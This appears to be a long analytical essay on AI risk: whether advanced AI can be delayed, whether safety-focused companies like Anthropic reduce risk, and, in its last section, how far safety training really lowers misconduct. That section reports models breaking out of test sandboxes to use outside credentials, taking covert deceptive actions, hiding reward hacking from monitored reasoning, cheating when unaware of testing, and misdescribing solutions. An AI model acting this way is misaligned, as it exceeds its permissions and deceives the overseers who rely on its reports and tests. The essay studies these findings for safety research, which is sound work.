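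Drago thinks such choices have already brought advanced AI decades closer. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret, and wealthy donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. The figure of "decades" is a guess. Barnett and colleagues would answer that developers use whatever becomes possible. They estimate from chip sales that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model only two years later. But in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas suggests that early funding and hardware favoured a different approach and may have delayed neural networks by decades.

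A delay can lower the risk even if the technology eventually arrives. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived now, and that each year of preparation removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. Ten years of preparation would reduce the chance to about 12%. If the preparation achieved nothing, the delay would only postpone the danger. Delay would also do harm. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, points to the lives that self-driving cars and other new technology could have saved.

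The same reply argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Barnett and colleagues may be right that agents will outcompete tools, and commercial demand has so far moved AI in that direction. But two agents that do the same job equally well could have different goals, and one might be much easier to inspect.

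Countries with the same technology often choose very different safeguards. US safety rules have made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, while Italy banned nuclear power and France embraced it. Ege Erdil, one of the three founders, seems to accept that this kind of choice is possible with AI. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that his median date for full automation is 2040, and that he and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs "a plan that actually makes sense".

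If the arrival of advanced AI is inevitable, alignment and oversight become more valuable. The moderate optimist gave each of the four routes to survival a 50% chance, so raising the chance of alignment to 60% lowered the probability of doom by only 1.25 points. If a technical plateau and a ban are both impossible, the same improvement lowers it by five points, from 25% to 20%. Someone who accepts the first four steps of the argument therefore has more reason to work on safety.

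Whether they should also hasten automation depends on the fifth step, that automation will do far more good than harm. The essay defends this step only briefly. In an article from earlier in 2025 that Drago quotes, Matthew Barnett, another founder, estimated about a two-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 100 years. The founders expect people to live on investments, government support or charity instead. Drago replies that governments that no longer need their citizens' work may not look after them. Even if the founders are right about income, they do not address here whether people would keep control of the machines.

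### Technologies that people held back

There is some historical evidence on the second step, that people can't prevent a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and its efforts collapsed within five years.

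They also explain away two apparent successes. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because people could burn coal and gas instead. They say human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but that a country that adopted it would wait decades for any advantage, so one generation without it shows little. This is a fair point about cloning, but Drago complains that the theory has become unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, the founders can say it was never decisive. The theory would still be wrong if everybody gave up a technology that promised quick and overwhelming advantages, but it is hard to judge how large the advantages would have been when nobody built the technology.

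AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The estimates below come from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which counted all three cases as ongoing in 2023.

| Technology | Benefit forgone | Restraint since | Likeness to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, though a taboo on research broke in 2006 | One project could affect the whole world, but AI research is far more developed and popular |
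| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | It needs large, visible facilities, as the biggest AI systems do, but it has close substitutes |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during Covid-19 | 1974, when the US created ethics review boards | Regulators could demand approval, but AI companies have more to gain by going ahead |

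These are huge sums to give up, but it is unclear who would have received them. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A company that finished its Covid vaccine a month or two earlier would have saved many lives without necessarily making much more money, whereas an AI company can sell each improvement to its customers. The three cases therefore show that people can hold back a technology worth trillions to the world, but they don't refute the founders' second step, which is about advantages to whoever adopts the technology.

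AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing among doctors and perhaps its existence. Scientists are especially influential while a field is small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

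These forces don't reliably target the most dangerous technologies. AI Impacts thinks Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. Norms against dangerous AI could have no effect, or they could restrict the wrong technology.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, and the one Barnett and colleagues prefer, because they give a state a military advantage it can't get elsewhere. Several states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But by Maas's count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union also abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, and nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

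Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technological delay or restraint, many of which need further study. The true number could be higher, because people forget weapons that were never built or assume they would never have worked. It could also be lower, because some cases may not have involved deliberate restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Many weapons programmes ended because of cost or political infighting rather than fear of the consequences.

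Even Maas doesn't expect restraint to be easy for AI. States found it easier to give up projects that one institution controlled, or that took many years, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. Many companies are developing AI, and it earns money at every stage. AI may also be hard to supervise. AI Impacts notes that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous AI or updating a search engine.

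Restraint also has to be more complete when one system can threaten everybody. Two nuclear power plants are perhaps twice as dangerous as one, so a country can halve the danger by building half as many. But if ten developers could each build a catastrophic AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 35%. It is encouraging that most states have not built nuclear weapons, but some have, and with AI a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

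### Speeding up protective technologies

If people can't stop a dangerous technology, they may still be able to develop protection against it first. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Drago's example is computer security, where tools for defence could in principle come before tools for attack. The strategy is compatible with inventions depending on earlier inventions, but it works only if people have some choice about which to develop next.

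Drago's best case is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar power long before it could compete with coal, and it became cheaper as manufacturers produced more. The usual rule for such a learning curve is that each doubling of total production lowers the cost by a constant fraction, b. After d doublings,

cost = starting cost × (1 − b)ᵈ

Under this rule, a small early difference can also persist. Suppose two designs start at the same cost, and each becomes 20% cheaper whenever its total production doubles. A subsidy pays for three doublings of the first design and none of the second. The first now costs about half as much, so buyers keep choosing it after the subsidy ends, and its lead grows. Economists call this path dependence. The process can also work against a technology. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut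 the number that companies built. AI Impacts argues that builders then had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheap and safe.

Drago hopes that AI that assists people can gain a similar lead over AI that replaces them, and wants investors to back it while ordinary people still have wages to spend. Other proposals include narrow systems that are superhuman at one scientific task, models that each serve a single person, and cheaper models that small groups can run themselves. Narrow systems would probably lower the risk from superintelligence if people used them instead of more general ones. Spreading powerful models widely is more doubtful, because it might prevent a few companies from gaining too much power but would make a dangerous system harder to find and switch off.

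The comparison with solar power is weak because electricity from a panel does the same work as electricity from coal. A safer AI design that is less capable can't replace a dangerous one so easily, and an early lead might not be enough to keep it in use. When Drago wrote, tools that assisted people were more useful than AI agents, which were still unreliable. Agents have since improved a great deal, which weakens that argument for assistive tools.

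Differential development looks more promising when the protective technology doesn't have to win customers from the dangerous one. Better cyberdefence is useful whatever kind of AI attacks the network, and a reliable way to detect deception in a model could also work on rivals' systems. Governments can also pay for things that the market wouldn't. Drago points to the race to the Moon, in which the United States developed technology that might otherwise have taken decades longer. That shows what a determined state can do when it knows what it wants to build, but nobody yet knows which protective technologies would be enough for superintelligence.

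### Importance and leverage

One can reject determinism and still doubt that anybody alive today can do much about AI. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel distinguishes a technology's importance from anyone's leverage over it. Electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on that would foreseeably have improved their effects in a lasting way. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well for people today would have had little idea what to do. To have leverage over the distant future, a person has to find something whose outcome is still unsettled and will last, and has to know which outcome is better.

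This is a serious objection to the common argument that people should work on AI simply because it will change everything. Garfinkel also doubted that early decisions usually last, since few institutions other than the major religions have stayed largely the same for more than a few centuries.

A commenter on the talk replied that an AI accident might kill everyone, whereas nothing comparable could have happened in the Industrial Revolution. This is the best reply, because extinction is permanent and we can know it is bad without predicting the values of the distant future. The Englishman would have had a much clearer idea of what to aim for if some steam engines had been capable of destroying the world. The commenter also said that people can affect the outcome through safety research and policy, but that is the claim in dispute, and the risk of extinction doesn't settle it.

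Another commenter gave some reason to think that people can steer technology. A wheel has only one good shape, but there may be many ways to build a powerful AI, and switching between them may be expensive. If so, early choices could affect which kind people end up with. How long the effect lasts would depend on how expensive switching is and on whether developers replace the early systems with something entirely different.

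When asked what makes AI different, Garfinkel acknowledged that people may gradually hand control to machines until they can no longer take it back. Such a handover would be lasting and important, but Garfinkel did not expect it soon and thought people could do little about one a thousand years away. That part of the objection has weakened since 2018, because many AI researchers now expect systems capable of taking over to arrive within decades or even years. Even in 2018, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI. Perhaps fewer than a hundred people in the world were then working on its very long-term effects, and no other cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future either.

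## Founding AI companies to make AI safer: help or backfire?

People who want to influence AI can try to build it themselves. OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were founded partly out of concern about superintelligence, and both are now among the leaders in the race to build it. People who share that concern disagree bitterly about whether these companies have reduced the danger.

### What the founders hoped to do

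Before OpenAI launched, Elon Musk, one of its first two chairs, had called AI arguably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015). The founding statement was calmer. In it, OpenAI (2015) found it hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, or how much it could do harm if built or used badly. Because nobody could predict when such AI would arrive, the founders wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would be a non-profit, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on launch day, and in that version the founders wanted AI to spread as widely "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

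In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that they wanted more capital to build safe artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Two years later, seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, a second safety-minded company. Former staff told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group did so partly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

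The founders believe that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how developers behave, so a careful company could lower the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

One way such a company could make AI safer is through research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near the human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A company without such models could not study those problems or methods. It could also set an example for other companies, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.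 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

A leading developer can also tell governments what is coming. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if alignment turned out to be practically impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. In June 2026 it asked for governments to have the power to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). But four months later, safety advocates complained that a bill it had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company would change the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

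### What rivals would have done instead

The problem of replaceability is that a company's counterfactual effect is only what it does minus what its rivals would have done in its place. If Anthropic did not exist, other firms would sell AI models to most of its customers, so most of its ordinary business makes little difference to the risk. Its safety research makes a difference to the extent that nobody else would have done it as soon or as well. The calculation also has to include its founders, who might have made OpenAI more careful if they had stayed there, though nobody knows by how much.

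Anthropic's early restraint shows how holding back achieves less when a competitor can go ahead instead. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The commercial race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's decision probably delayed the race by about half a year at most.

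The same reasoning can excuse a company's harmful acts, since a rival might have done them a few months later, but the excuse is poor if the company makes the rival move faster. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic* that the 2023 statement hardly discussed this effect. The statement did not explain how Anthropic would affect other developers, why they would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, funders and staff would resist the large incentives to speed up.

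### A careful company that brings the danger closer

In the earlier example of the value of delay, which used invented numbers, the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a twentieth with each year of preparation. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in ten years without the new company, when the risk would be about 12%. Suppose also that the company's models replace others that would have accounted for 30% of that risk, and that they are half as risky. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 10.2%.

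But the company also brings the date forward. If dangerous AI arrives one year sooner, the risk is 10.7%, which is still an improvement. If it arrives four years sooner, the risk is 12.5%, and the intervention has backfired. In general,

risk with the company ÷ risk without it = [s ÷ 2 + (1 − s) × k] ÷ (1 − g)ᵈ

Here s is the share of the risk that the company takes over, k is the factor by which it multiplies the risk from its rivals' models, g is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of preparation removes, and d is how many years earlier the date becomes. The company does harm when the ratio is above 1.

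| Assumption | Acceleration that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| As above (s = 30%, k = 1, g = 5%) | 3.2 years |
| The company takes over only 10% of the risk | 1.0 year |
| A year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk | 1.5 years |
| Rivals copy its methods and their risk falls by a tenth | 4.8 years |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up and their risk rises by a tenth | 1.6 years |

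If competition makes the rivals' models about 21% more dangerous, that cancels the benefit of the company's own care, even if the date does not move. And if the developers it displaces would have been equally careful, the halving is not a benefit of founding the company, so nothing offsets the acceleration.

The value of a year of preparation may be the hardest number to guess. Anthropic's case for studying the strongest models implies that years of preparation without them are worth little, and MIRI's lack of success with theory gives that some support. If so, reaching powerful models early does less harm than the example suggests. But the years just before superintelligence, when researchers have strong models to study, would then be the most valuable, and a race shortens that period too. By September 2026 Amodei was worried about this himself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026)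 called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

### Did the warnings start the race?

Critics of the safety movement say it has hastened what it feared. In 2025 one outside critic argued that the "doomers" had inspired entrepreneurs to build superintelligence by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. The critic expected the movement to make the same mistake with governments, which would respond by developing AI for military use rather than stopping it.

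The founders' own statements support part of this charge. Worry about AI helped create OpenAI, and Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's future founders also helped show in 2019 that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and their team led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This work very likely sped up the field.

Mechanize's founders estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after it became possible. If others would have followed within two years, OpenAI's acceleration of AI is below the break-even point in the first row of the table but above it in three of the other rows.

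The companies' defence holds only if they make AI much safer without speeding it up much. Amodei concedes that these aims conflict, because the race to the top works best for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that racing to superintelligence to set a good example leads others to race too, and that a company can set the example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, though less powerfully. He also defends Anthropic more broadly by pointing to occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead, and by arguing that if it stopped, authoritarian states might build AI first.

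Many former allies no longer accept this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants AI development halted, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns to speed it up. The signatures show how much trust Anthropic has lost, but people with such different aims probably don't agree on how much it changes the risk.

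### What happened to the safety frameworks

If the race to the top works, rivals will copy a leader's good practices, and outsiders can check whether they do. The clearest case is the safety framework, a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe such frameworks as a basis for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

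This is good evidence that safety practices can spread, though some of that spread might have happened without Anthropic. METR, the testing organisation, helped develop the idea and promoted it to other companies.

The original policy also contained a demanding promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced its policy and dropped the promise to pause. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

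The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives a fuller reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which it will rarely have in a close race.

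This applies replaceability as company policy. The reasoning is sound within limits, but it was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before a pause had put it at that disadvantage. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitments were binding. In the comments, a critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said they were binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

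Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research under its new policy. Roughly, this means that the company expects AI to help double the pace of progress. Its plans for this point include logging all critical development work, searching the logs for misconduct by people or AI systems, and publishing risk reports that outsiders review, but not an automatic pause.

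Outside review has already been useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it might help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means a leading company can't fully inform the public without also informing its rivals.

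Anthropic then slowed down, though no binding rule required it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

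In the example above, a six-week delay by the whole industry would lower the risk by about 0.07 percentage points, and a delay by one company would lower it less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The delays could reduce the risk more if rivals copied them. OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits at about the same time, but a company gives up much less by proposing limits than by delaying.

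### When nobody can tell whether it helped

A real founder has to guess the numbers in the example, and may not be able to tell from those guesses whether the company helps. If the founder can't rule out speeding up AI by as little as six months or as much as five years, the risk with the company could be anywhere from 10.4% to 13.2%, compared with 12% without it.

Philosophers call this kind of problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper "Cluelessness" begins with an easy case, which she calls simple cluelessness. Helping somebody across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and one of those people might become a dictator. But not helping could have the same result, and there is no reason to think either is more likely to. The unforeseen effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and one can act on the foreseen benefit.

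Complex cluelessness is harder to resolve. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect an act to have large indirect effects, both good and bad, but there isn't enough evidence to weigh them against each other. For example, a charity that saves lives in a poor country may change the size of that country's population, which could be good or bad for later generations. Any single estimate of how likely these effects are would be arbitrary, so a reasonable person might accept a range of probabilities. If the act's expected effect is good under some of those probabilities and bad under others, one can't say that it is better than not acting. Founding an AI company fits this description well, because there are good reasons to expect both safer models and a faster race.

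In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument to effects that nobody has thought of. People can't give a precise probability to something they can't describe, so he thinks they should be very unsure about the total effect of any attempt to improve the far future, including work on AI safety. The field's history gives this view some support. When Holden Karnofsky warned in 2012 that the Singularity Institute might raise the risk, he was thinking of dangerous designs, not of the rival companies that similar fears would help launch.

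Greaves and William MacAskill considered cluelessness in their 2021 paper and still defended spending on AI safety. One reply to cluelessness is that some acts have a narrower range of possible effects than others. Suppose an outside group develops a way to detect deception in AI models. The method directly lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, and its side effects could lower the risk by a further 0.1 points or raise it by 0.2. The method then helps on every estimate in the range, lowering the risk by 0.1 to 0.4 points overall, even though its direct benefit is much smaller than the one the careful company hoped for.

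DiGiovanni could ask how anyone knows the side effects are so small when the list of them is incomplete. There is no proof that they are. But if unknown effects make the range so wide that no act is ever better than another, the argument gives no reason to prefer doing nothing.

It also helps to choose acts that people can reverse if they cause unexpected harm. A donor can stop funding a research project at the end of a grant. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its shareholders value it at about $1 trillion, so stopping would be far harder than in 2021.

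## Training models to misbehave less: does it lower the risk from superintelligence?

Anthropic defends building powerful models partly by arguing that some safety research needs them. Much of that research tries to train models out of bad conduct, and by the developers' own measurements it often succeeds. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported misconduct falling by more than 90%. But Google has described a training run in which conduct seemed to improve in a similar way while it was probably getting worse.

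### Sandboxes built to leak

Developers often run an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when they find a flaw in a sandbox. The testers give a model a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leave something outside that would help it finish. The test covers 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell or permit it to leave the sandbox. A more secure sandbox surrounds the faulty one to protect real systems.

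*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Mythos 5, from earlier that year, did so in 39%.

The size of the improvement depends on which behaviour one counts. Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable claim to permission. Yang gives the rate of unauthorised use as 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. But the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

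Anthropic is not sure why its models improved, but suspects that training on examples about respecting boundaries helped. Some of the same benefit is available without training. When the testers described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Adding a way to report flaws and an automatic check on each command reduced unauthorised use to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. The worst-behaved model with these safeguards did better than the best-behaved one without them. That is encouraging for oversight, but it also means that a low rate of misconduct in a finished product is weak evidence of the model's own inclinations.

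### Training against covert misconduct

In 2025 OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to train models against "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) wrote rules against covert action and deception, and trained two models to reason about the rules before acting. They then tried the models on 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks.

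| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The tests differed from the training, so the models had learned something more general than how to behave in a few familiar situations, which makes the result stronger than many reports of this kind. But a few serious failures remained, and the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this belief experimentally, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested and more if they didn't. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

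They also worried that training against deception might teach a model to deceive more carefully. Their main protection was that people can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of bad intent. This protection only works if training leaves that reasoning honest.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were reward hacking, like the boat-racing agent's circling. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

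Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and produced no model that Google sells. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with hacking. Over the same period, features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

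If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while those the model admitted to fell only from about 89 to about 80. Anyone watching only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

### From a lower score to a lower risk

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". A better score reflects a change in behaviour only if the model also acts better when nobody is testing it. Better behaviour lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the misconduct was of a dangerous kind and the improvement persists in systems powerful enough to cause one.

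One can write the expected effect as a product:

fall in risk = R × q × b × c

Here R is the risk of catastrophe, q is the share of that risk that comes from the kind of misconduct the training targets, b is the fraction of that misconduct that the training removes in real use, and c is the chance that the improvement carries over to superintelligence. If R is 10%, q is 50%, b is 90% and c is 10%, the training lowers the risk by R × q × b × c, or 0.45 percentage points. Raising b to 99% would cut the remaining misconduct in a company's results tenfold, but it would lower the risk by only 0.045 points more. Raising c to 20% instead would lower it by 0.45 points more.

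In Google's run, b was probably negative, although the wording improved. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's results, b is probably positive, but nobody knows how large it is.

The value of q is also unclear. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1, it found certain kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and this misconduct was aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at some goal of the model's own. Training away overeager shortcuts might do little about a system that seeks power for itself. But a more capable system could get out of control by habitually ignoring limits to finish a job, so it would be premature to set q at zero.

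### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. This makes test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use, much as how someone drives beside a police car is a poor guide to how they drive on an empty road.

The newest models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure includes passing suspicions that may not have affected what the model did. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a stricter measure from Anthropic. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then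 scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had in 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

Some simple algebra shows why that matters. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, t its rate of misconduct in those runs, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is

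r = a × t + (1 − a) × u

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so t is zero and u is r ÷ (1 − a). The table applies this formula to Mythos 5.2's 3.1%.

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate of misconduct in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 96% | 77.5% |

The 43% and the 96% come from other tests, so this is an illustration, not an estimate. The sandbox result is still very informative if suspicion matters in fewer than half the runs. But if it matters in nearly all of them, a model could produce the same result and still misbehave more than Mythos 5 whenever it doesn't suspect it is being observed. I think that is unlikely, but the 3.1% alone can't rule it out.

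A better approach is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. Peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by taking one task on which models tend to cheat and adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

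| | Cheating without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who ran only the version with the added line would conclude that the newer model cheats 87% less than the older one. Without the line, it cheats 40% less, which is still a substantial improvement. So the training, or whatever else changed between the two models, seems to have improved the behaviour somewhat and the measured result much more. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and it sometimes misdescribed its solutions in a way that nearly fooled the tester.

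Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose moved its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved it in the other. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. This may explain why Peralice's added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentions behaviour as well as a benchmark.

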